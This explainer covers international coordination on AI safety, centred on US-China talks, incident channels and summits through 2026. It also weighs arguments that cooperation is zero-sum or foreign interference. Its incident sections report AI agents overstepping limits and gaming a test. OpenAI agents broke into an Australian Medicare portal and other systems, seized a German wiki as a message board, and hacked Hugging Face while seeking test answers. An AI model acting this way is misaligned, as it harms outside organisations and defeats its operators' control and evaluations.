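# International coordination on AI safety and the charge that it is zero-sum or foreign interference

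## What governments and researchers coordinate on, and through which channels

International coordination on AI safety is any joint action by people or governments of different countries to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. It includes scientists' joint assessments of the risks, and would include a treaty limiting what companies in the signatory states may build. Most of the effort concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, make these models. The dangers that prompt coordination include AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI help in making biological weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

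Governments held their first summit on AI safety in November 2023. By the autumn of 2026, the United States and China had opened an official dialogue on AI, while American lawmakers were asking for investigations of foreign influence on the country's AI debates. Critics of coordination make two main charges. The first is that competition over AI is zero-sum, so any agreement with China gives away part of an American lead. The second is that calls for international rules serve a foreign government's purposes, or even originate with it. The strength of each charge depends on the kind of coordination the critic has in mind, because countries take on very different commitments under the existing arrangements.

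### Four levels of coordination

Exchanging research requires the least commitment from governments. The ongoing example is the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to the panel that advised on its first edition in January 2025. The report draws mainly on published science, so governments can send experts without revealing secrets or taking on obligations.

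Incident notification means one government telling another about a dangerous AI event. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for this. Governments risk more by sending these notifications than by exchanging research, because the sender admits that something has gone wrong at home and may reveal what its companies' models can do. So far the channel exists only as an agreement, and neither government has published working rules for it.

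Common testing standards would let evaluators in different countries test models the same way and compare results. Friendly governments have begun this work through their AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, and a wider group of institutes had several teams put the same questions to one openly available model to see how far their results agreed. These governments are sharing methods, but no country has committed to keeping a model off the market because it failed another country's test.

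Binding limits are rules that developers or states must obey. The closest international example is the European Union's AI Act, which applies in 27 countries and since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce their "systemic risks". American and Chinese companies that offer such models in the EU must also comply. The EU has its own legislature and courts, but no similar institutions have authority over both the United States and China. No treaty, between those two countries or worldwide, limits the training or release of frontier models.

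A person can consistently support a notification channel and oppose a treaty, but much of the public argument over "cooperation with China" doesn't distinguish between them. The objection that an agreement gives up the lead in AI applies most strongly to binding limits, which could stop a country from doing something it would otherwise do. It applies less obviously to a telephone line, though a critic can still ask what the messages would disclose.

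### Official talks, private talks and the line between influence and interference

Diplomats call talks between governments "track one" and talks between private experts of different countries "track two". Only track one can commit a state, but in track two a retired general or a university scientist can suggest an idea that an official could not, and can drop it without anyone having lost a negotiation. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track two dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The distinction between the tracks is not always clear, because many Chinese participants work for state universities and some Americans move in and out of government.

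This exchange of ideas gives rise to the second charge, foreign interference, which should be distinguished from foreign influence. Foreign influence is any attempt by a foreign state or person to affect another country's policy or opinion, whether open or hidden, lawful or not. It includes ordinary diplomacy. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, exercised influence when he declared after the September 2026 summit that AI could not develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States, as reported in ABC Color's *Canciller chino ve en la visita de Xi a Washington* (2026). So did Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, when he spoke in May of putting American best practices and values into AI guardrails and then rolling them out to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

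Foreign interference is foreign influence that is covert, deceptive, coercive or unlawful. If an intelligence service secretly paid an American group to campaign for a halt to AI development, that would be interference even if all the group's arguments were sound. A Chinese professor who signs a public statement under his own name and speaks for himself is not interfering, even if the statement serves the Chinese government's interests. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) is one of the US laws that covers this. With some exemptions, it requires people who do political work for a foreign principal (a government, party, company or person abroad) to register with the Department of Justice and disclose the relationship. The work itself is legal, but hiding whom it is for is an offence.

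Every government that takes part in a summit hopes to influence the others, so proof of influence does little to show interference. A charge of interference needs evidence of something more specific, such as concealed money, instructions or threats.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

The British government convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories recognised that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and agreed to study the risks together. The declaration imposes no specific obligations, which helps explain why such a wide range of governments signed it.

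At the follow-up in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Later summits moved away from the original subject of safety, and their titles reflected the change. France held an "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025, where China signed the closing statement and the United States and Britain declined to. India held an "AI Impact Summit" in Delhi in February 2026, where development and access to the technology were high on the agenda.

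The Seoul summit also led to something more durable, a network of government AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States had announced the first two institutes around the time of Bletchley, and other governments copied them. Ten members, including Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, met in San Francisco in November 2024 to compare testing methods. The word "safety" became politically contentious for this group too. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the network later took a name that emphasized measurement and evaluation. China has never been a member and does not take part in the joint tests, but a group of Chinese institutions formed a counterpart association in early 2025 that the network's members can talk to.

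The United Nations has the widest membership of these channels, but it is where the United States and China agree least. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a forty-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 over American objections. In the week of 21 September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A day later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for shared international rules, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

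Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed to the Council that governments work through the levels described above in three steps. They would first agree on small prohibitions that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop systems to verify each other's commitments, and finally create a global alert system. Governments have so far worked in the opposite order, starting with alerts.

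China has meanwhile built its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It began in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg. Beijing presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Several middle powers issued their own declaration that September.

Among the private channels, the International Dialogues on AI Safety deal most directly with frontier risks. They bring together senior Western and Chinese scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada, Stuart Russell from California, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from Beijing. The group met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power,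 helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, or deceiving its makers about its abilities. In Venice they urged states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. These are track-two texts, and no government has adopted them as law. They still matter to the dispute because Chinese and Western scientists endorsed stricter limits than their governments have accepted.

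### Geneva, and two years without a second round

Two rivals cannot easily discuss their weaknesses at summits with dozens of delegations, so Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open a separate government channel on AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology sector. The meeting lasted a day and produced no joint statement, and the two sides held no second round.

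In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow and included no way to verify it, but both governments recorded it in their written accounts of the meeting.

Contact on AI resumed in May 2026, when Trump travelled to Beijing. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC at the time that the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. The Daily Signal reported that he did not think the discussions would be taking place if China were leading the race. On this view, the talks depend on the American lead, which reverses the usual objection to them. The interview also helps explain why a Treasury secretary was handling the issue. His department was then working with the eleven largest American banks to patch software weaknesses, as it prepared for a new class of models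 that had begun with Anthropic's Mythos.

The Beijing summit created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, but talks on AI came only in September. In the days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry afterwards called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already discussed it in Geneva. According to Roytburg, Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. The proposal followed a summer in which AI agents under test had broken into outside companies' systems. New York also hosted that month's trade consultations, so economic officials were now handling AI alongside tariffs and soybeans, whereas security officials and diplomats had handled it in Geneva.

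### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), Dylan Welch advised low expectations. He said recent dealings between the United States and China had been mostly frustrating, and that the two countries approached AI with different priorities, politics and business models. On the morning of the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position. Some hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

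The formal terms appeared in two separate documents at the end of the visit. The American terms come from a White House fact sheet, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces its sentences on AI. The Chinese terms come from an eight-point release, which KBC's *China, US forge eight-point consensus after Xi-Trump talks* (2026) summarises. The two sets of terms match closely on the core points.

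| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A China-US AI dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Word for the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | The release keeps "AI" |
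| Limits on development | None | None |

The clearest difference is over terminology. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, arguing that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. An "SI incident" in the American text therefore means an AI incident, although researchers normally reserve "super intelligence" for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability. The White House presented the new term as something both leaders had agreed to use. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was more reserved the next day, saying that Beijing respected the American choice and looked for more communication to reach consensus, ABC Color reported. This is a minor but early case of the two governments describing the same conversation differently.

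The two sides also differ in what they built on the shared phrases. Both documents describe a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Wang Yi told reporters afterwards that fairness means rejecting a zero-sum game and not seeking unilateral absolute advantage, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). No American official has accepted that reading, and it is hard to reconcile with the administration's stated aim of staying ahead in AI. Wang also said that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*. That would be a meaningful commitment if it were in both texts, but the American sentences on AI offer only an exchange of views and a channel.

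The Chinese side reported, outside the eight points, that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This memorandum is separate from the AI channel, though officials could well use both to discuss an AI-caused accident that looked like an attack.

Neither government promised to slow, pause or cap the development of any model, offer inspections, or share test results. The United States did not grant one of Xi's main requests, to relax its controls on advanced chips. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* described the summit as producing few breakthroughs. The two governments intended to set up the channel but had yet to settle what should trigger a message or who would staff the line. Specialists who spoke to VOA, the American state broadcaster, expected the talks to remain this limited. Chris McGuire of the Council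 on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how each views the risks and what each can do about them within its own system.

### November 2026: the Bessent speech and Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the non-profit National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released, he hoped for an exchange of best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before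 release, ways to keep human judgment in command of the technology, and a direct channel for either country to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models.

Bessent said in the speech that the two sides had agreed to establish the alert channel, but he spoke less firmly about the exchange on testing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Americans "expect" it, and the September terms do not mention testing. Such an exchange would still be research exchange, one step short of common standards, because each country would go on testing its own models in its own way. Bessent also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, and said that their interests would not always coincide.

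Six days later the Commerce Department showed what he meant by tightening export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in third countries. The rule required licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead, lasted about an hour and was by all accounts friendly. The administration evidently sees no contradiction in restricting China's access to chips and talking to it about accidents in the same week, and Beijing was willing to talk despite the restrictions.

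It is less clear what Shenzhen added on AI. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding that people must have a part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that the technology must not act on its own in "major military actions". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If it holds, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

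For now, the agreement rests on an American report of a conversation, and it carries less weight than the Lima sentence did. No written statement after the talks included it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out. In the Chinese version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi had said the same in September, and the statement does not mention weapons. Bessent also described the deal in two ways in the same interview. He first said it covered "any military decisions", which would include a drone picking its target, and then restated it as covering "major military actions", which might mean only the launch of a campaign. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans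 in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The nature of the dialogue's promised November round is also unclear. The Korea Times thought the "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' own meeting, while VOA expected talks around or during the APEC summit. Reports from Shenzhen describe what the two presidents discussed but mention no working session among officials or technical staff.

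In his speech to the APEC leaders that week, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, along with anything that might control or stifle it, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported. Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, and on 20 November he spoke at the White House of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), a report for The Epoch Times. These statements can be reconciled if he objects to worldwide bodies but not to a deal between two leaders. However, his opposition to anything that might control AI fits that reading poorly, and he named no rule that either country would adopt.

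Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" in the AI race, but that human control over major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". China's readout promised a further document, an action plan for the "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

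## The case for cooperation: risks that cross borders

Advocates of cooperation distinguish the contest for better AI from dangers that have little to do with who wins it, much as Bessent did after Shenzhen. They argue that an accident, a theft or a misunderstanding in one country can hurt people in another, so each government has a stake in how carefully the other's companies work. They do not claim that the United States and China trust each other. The argument has several parts, and they do not all support the same kind of agreement.

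### Harm that spills over

An AI accident can hurt people in a country that had no say in how the developer worked. Economists call this an externality, meaning harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent $15 million of expected damage, $6 million of it at home and $9 million abroad. The precaution is worth taking for the world, but a government that counts only its own citizens' losses will not require it. If every government reasons this way, they all spend too little on prevention. Countries in similar positions would gain from a deal in which each pays for precautions that protect the others. Security against theft poses the same problem. Thieves who copy a powerful model from a laboratory in California can use it against targets anywhere, while the laboratory and its government pay for all the security.

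The clearest example so far of a cross-border risk did little damage. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) gained unauthorised access to files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made this public in September and said the agent had been researching public medical spending, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a reconstruction from documents tabled in parliament, puts the intrusion in the early hours of 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). The agent was internal to OpenAI, lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the Australians that the agent had read parts of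 the portal's internal program files and settings, and that a review had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Albanese said there was no evidence that the network had been compromised more widely, but he called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

An American company's agent thus took non-public files from an Australian government system, and nobody in Australia had had a say in how OpenAI tested it. Medicare was one of several targets. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI's agents had got into at least five Australian government websites and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that a swarm of its agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it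 as a message board.

These cases show that harm can travel this way, but they provide little evidence of how large it could be. They also suggest that the arithmetic above overstates the problem for some developers. OpenAI faced consequences for what happened in Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney in October to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry, and the government began drafting new rules. A company that wants customers abroad has much more reason to care about foreigners' losses than a military laboratory or a firm that sells only at home.

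### Accidents that look like attacks

A government that finds an intruder in its networks has to work out who sent it and why, but if the intruder is an AI agent, it may have broken in without anyone sending it. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, posted *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The company did not know whose AI it was, or whether someone had got round the safeguards of a commercial model or was running a freely available one. It hired outside investigators and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, much as it would have done with a human criminal. On 20 July Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the break-in as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

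The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that several of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models were looking for the answers to the test. In a longer account from August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote that the agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". According to the same account, a security alert on 19 July set off an investigation, and by 20 July OpenAI had connected its models to the break-in. So for four days after Hugging Face went public, neither company knew whose agents were responsible.

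Both companies are American, so no government had to decide whether a foreign power had attacked it. The same thing could happen to a Chinese power company or an American weapons laboratory. Officials would see a skilled and persistent intruder and might trace it to a computer in the rival's territory. They could easily conclude that the rival had attacked, and they might have to choose a response before anyone knew what had happened. The case for the notification channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is that a prompt message from the other government could prevent retaliation for something nobody intended.

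However, a government can only report an accident it knows about. OpenAI says it learned of the Medicare intrusion in August, during a retrospective review. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message the following afternoon. Information Age found that the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the matter nine days after the email. Australia's own systems had not detected the breach. A hotline between Washington and Canberra would have carried no warning for most of the summer, and Australia's membership of the network of safety institutes did not bring one sooner.

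Companies may also keep quiet about what they know. OpenAI confirmed the takeover of the German website only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay silent, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. If there is no such standard, an international channel will be of little use until each country requires its own developers to report. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting there and in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

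The recipient of a message also needs a reason to believe it, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. OpenAI could support its account by bringing in the security firm CrowdStrike and by letting two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish their own investigation of how the models had behaved. The United States and China have not agreed on anyone who could investigate an incident between them.

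### The least careful developer

For some dangers, a single failure in one country is enough to endanger others. In an invented example, nine developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance per year of losing a dangerous model to thieves or losing control of it, and a tenth has a 5 per cent chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 5.9 per cent. Halving the risk at all nine careful developers would reduce that only to 5.4 per cent, while halving it at the careless one would reduce it to 3.4 per cent. A government whose companies are already careful therefore gets more protection from improving the worst foreign laboratory than from tightening its own rules again.

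Xue Lan, who studies technology policy at Tsinghua University and chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, told an American audience in April 2026, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

OpenAI expects more developers to be able to cause such a failure. In its August account, it wrote that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, since its own lapse looks less unusual if everyone will soon face the same problem. But powerful models are already widely available. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish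 an investigator from an attacker. The American company instead reconstructed the break-in with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu that anyone can download and run. Attackers can download the same model, and no later agreement could recall the copies.

The argument about the least careful developer fits theft and loss of control better than it fits ordinary hacking, because the most capable defender can protect everybody from hacking. OpenAI's models found software flaws, which the company reported to the software's maker, and a fix protects every customer, in China as much as in the United States. A country worried mainly about hacking can do a lot by finding and fixing flaws itself, without the other side's cooperation.

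### Safety work under competitive pressure

Testing and containment take time and computing power, and a developer that fears being overtaken may do less of both. Each side might prefer that everyone be careful, but neither wants to be the only careful one. Theorists have modelled this problem as a game. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal who wants AI development to slow down, says the two replies he hears most are "what about China?" and that nothing can stop the technology anyway.

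Events at OpenAI support the first half of this argument, that safety measures slow development. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company imposed strict controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity", in the words of its July statement, and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. These events also count somewhat against the second half, because OpenAI slowed down without any promise from a competitor to do the same. But it did so only after its models had broken into another company. A team inside OpenAI had noticed agents getting forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not grasp what it meant. Haste may have contributed to that, but the incident does not prove it.

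Much of this competitive pressure comes from within the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so Congress could relieve the pressure between them with a rule that binds both. An agreement with Beijing would help with the rest, which comes from Chinese developers or from American officials who fear them. How much is left depends on how close Chinese companies are to their American rivals and on whether American executives mean what they say about Chinese competition.

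### From safe zones to a halt

Speakers in Washington who have argued for cooperation differ widely on how much of it they want. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a 75-minute discussion at the Capitol on 29 April 2026 with four researchers, two of whom joined online from China. Sanders compared AI to nuclear weapons and pandemics, which rival powers had worked on together. Bessent and parts of the press quickly criticized the event.

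Xue made the most modest proposal, that the United States and China work together in "safe zones" where both have an interest in doing so. He named safety standards, technology and protocols. He proposed these zones because he acknowledged the rivalry between the two governments, but he called the idea of an AI race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative" and said the real race was a global one to build the best model that is also safe and reliable. He also wanted the two powers to help poorer countries gain access to AI. He said existing efforts fell short because nobody can foresee all the risks, technology changes faster than rules do, and geopolitics keeps the main AI countries apart.

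His own institute's summary of the panel goes into more detail. The Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) lists joint work on safety technologies, mutual recognition of standards, interoperability protocols and shared systems for monitoring risks. Joint research is the easiest of these. Mutual recognition is much harder because it would normally require American regulators to accept a Chinese finding that a model meets the standard, and Chinese regulators to accept an American one.

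Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wanted a halt to superintelligence, as researchers use the word rather than as the White House does. He told the panel that there is no scientific evidence that anyone could keep such a system safe, and no practical way to do it. He, Xue and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also spoke that evening, had all backed a statement to this effect. Xue's safe zones are therefore better read as a starting point than as the most he would accept.

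Zeng also argued that perfectly safe AI may be mathematically impossible, citing the limits that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing found in formal proof. He overstated what follows from their results, which rule out a general method for settling every such question but do not rule out proving a particular system safe. His practical conclusion, that developers should make their systems as safe as they can before moving on to stronger ones, does not depend on the mathematics. He was more hopeful than Krueger about the long run and thought people might one day build a superintelligence that cares for them.

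Tegmark put the chance of disaster from unregulated development well above 20 per cent, and Krueger put it above 50 per cent if nobody acts. Both figures are personal judgements, made without a method that others could check. Krueger thought the main obstacle to cooperation was a lack of will. He did not believe the US government had ever proposed to China that the two countries stop together.

Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, takes a position between safe zones and a halt. It proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. Only global cooperation requires a foreign government to take part. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. In July, employees of AI companies had signed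 a letter with a similar title, *Pacing the Frontier*, so concern about the pace also comes from people who build the models. A leading company can gain when its rivals agree to slow down, which is a reason to look closely at the terms Amodei would accept but does not make him wrong about the danger.

Some former American officials want talks for a different reason, which is to learn what China is doing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, as saying in July that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. She regarded it as a matter of self-preservation for the United States. On her view, a meeting can be worthwhile even if it produces no agreement, because the Americans learn from it.

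### What self-interest can support without trust

Critics' common objection that China will not keep its promises doesn't apply to Chu's argument, because she asks for none. A drawback of her argument is that Chinese officials learn from the meetings too, and Chu spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. If each delegation suspects the other of coming to look for vulnerabilities to exploit, both will say less about the accidents they most need to discuss.

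Helping a rival avoid accidents can also be self-interested. If a Chinese laboratory's failure could hurt Americans, Americans gain when that laboratory learns a better way to contain its models, whatever its government intends, as long as the method does not also make the models more powerful. Warning a rival about one's own accident is self-interested too, because the sender wants to avoid retaliation. The receiver needs some way to check the warning, but does not have to trust the sender's general good faith.

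Tegmark believes that self-interest can support far more than this. He told the panel that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other when they discussed nuclear disarmament, but each knew that launching a nuclear attack would be suicide. He expects the same logic to hold for superintelligence once security officials understand that whoever builds it first will be the first to lose control of it. Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to be overthrown, so he thinks both would choose not to build it and would want everyone else to do the same.

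The comparison is helpful, but it covers both deterrence and disarmament. Fear of retaliation was enough to deter a nuclear attack. Disarmament took more than fear, and the 1987 treaty in which Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a class of missiles let each side inspect the other's sites. Both leaders also knew what a nuclear weapon does. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and a government that thinks its own engineers could control one may see an advantage in building it, even though Tegmark considers that suicidal. His argument becomes strong only if both governments come to share his view of the danger and each knows that the other does.

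Limits on development require the most trust. A country that stops at an agreed point falls behind if its rival secretly continues, so it needs either confidence in the rival or a way to catch it cheating. The same is true of any deal to relieve the pressure to cut safety work. This is why some supporters of talks still want to keep an advantage. Brendan Steinhauser heads the Alliance for Secure AI, which makes the case for AI safety to American conservatives. He told Axios, in *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, that the government must talk to China "from a position of strength".

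### Harms that stay at home

Many of the harms that people fear from AI can be addressed without a treaty. An employer that uses a biased hiring program, or a company whose chatbot damages a child's mental health, is subject to the laws of the country where it operates. On the Sanders panel, Tegmark first proposed that the United States treat AI companies as it treats sandwich shops, which must pass an inspection before they sell anything. Zeng described Chinese rules, issued jointly by ten ministries, on AI services that imitate people, including limits on how they may deal with children. Neither measure requires the other country's agreement. Supporters of cooperation weaken their case when they list job losses and children's screen time alongside loss of control, as if the same agreement would deal with all of them.

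Australia is responding to a harm from abroad with domestic law. In November its government presented 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the breaches, including compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within set deadlines and a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The cabinet accepted the review in full and plans legislation for 2027, with a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose penalties, Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reported. For now, the government will only consider the criminal offence.

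The Australian approach depends on the developer wanting something from Australia. OpenAI wants to operate there, but Altman still declined to attend the October hearing and sent Kwon. The Australian government would have far less leverage over a foreign military laboratory or a company with no Australian customers. It also needs a company's consent to inspect a model that the company tests abroad and never sells. The model behind the Medicare intrusion was an internal model of this kind.

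The governments with real power over such models are those of the countries where the developers are based, which for frontier AI are mostly the United States and China. If each made its own companies contain their models and report accidents promptly, people in other countries would be much safer, even without a treaty. Each government could start now for the sake of its own citizens. The two need an agreement for precautions that neither will take alone, either because most of the benefit would go to foreigners or because its companies would fall behind a rival that skipped them.

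## The case that cooperation means giving up the lead

Many critics of cooperation accept that AI is dangerous. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States needed "some guardrails, some safety measures", according to the Associated Press article *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. But he opposed a moratorium because he expected China to overtake American companies while they waited. President Trump, who has called the fear that AI threatens humanity a "hoax", also cites China as a reason not to slow down.

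Critics make four separate arguments for this position, often without distinguishing them. One is that AI decides military and economic power, so a country that is ahead should not agree to slow down. Another is that China could secretly break an agreement that the United States would keep. Some critics care most about who writes the world's rules for AI, and they expect the leading country to do it. Others object to any foreign or global body having authority over American companies, whichever country is ahead.

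### What a lead is for

The Trump administration set out its AI policy in July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan starts from the premise that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described it in Delhi as "a strategy for winning the AI race" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

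People who say cooperation means giving up the lead argue that AI strengthens a country in many fields at once. The same models can write software, help design weapons and search foreign networks for flaws, so a country that falls behind in AI may be unable to make up the loss in another field. On this view, if two countries agree to stop developing AI, the leader gives up gains it was about to make, while the other country stops falling further behind.

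Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at a Washington think tank in June 2026 that if the United States has a new model six days before China, it can use the model to find and fix holes in its own software. If China is six days ahead, he said, it can exploit those holes instead. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who spoke beside him, called the contest a moral race as well as an economic and military one, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). In Mast's example, even a brief lead would be worth having, whether or not anyone wins the race for good.

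A lead could also make AI safer. Trump said in September that winning would help to deal with the risks. A developer that is months ahead of its rival can spend some of that time on testing and still be first. Supporters of cooperation who worry about companies cutting corners therefore have some reason to want one country clearly in front.

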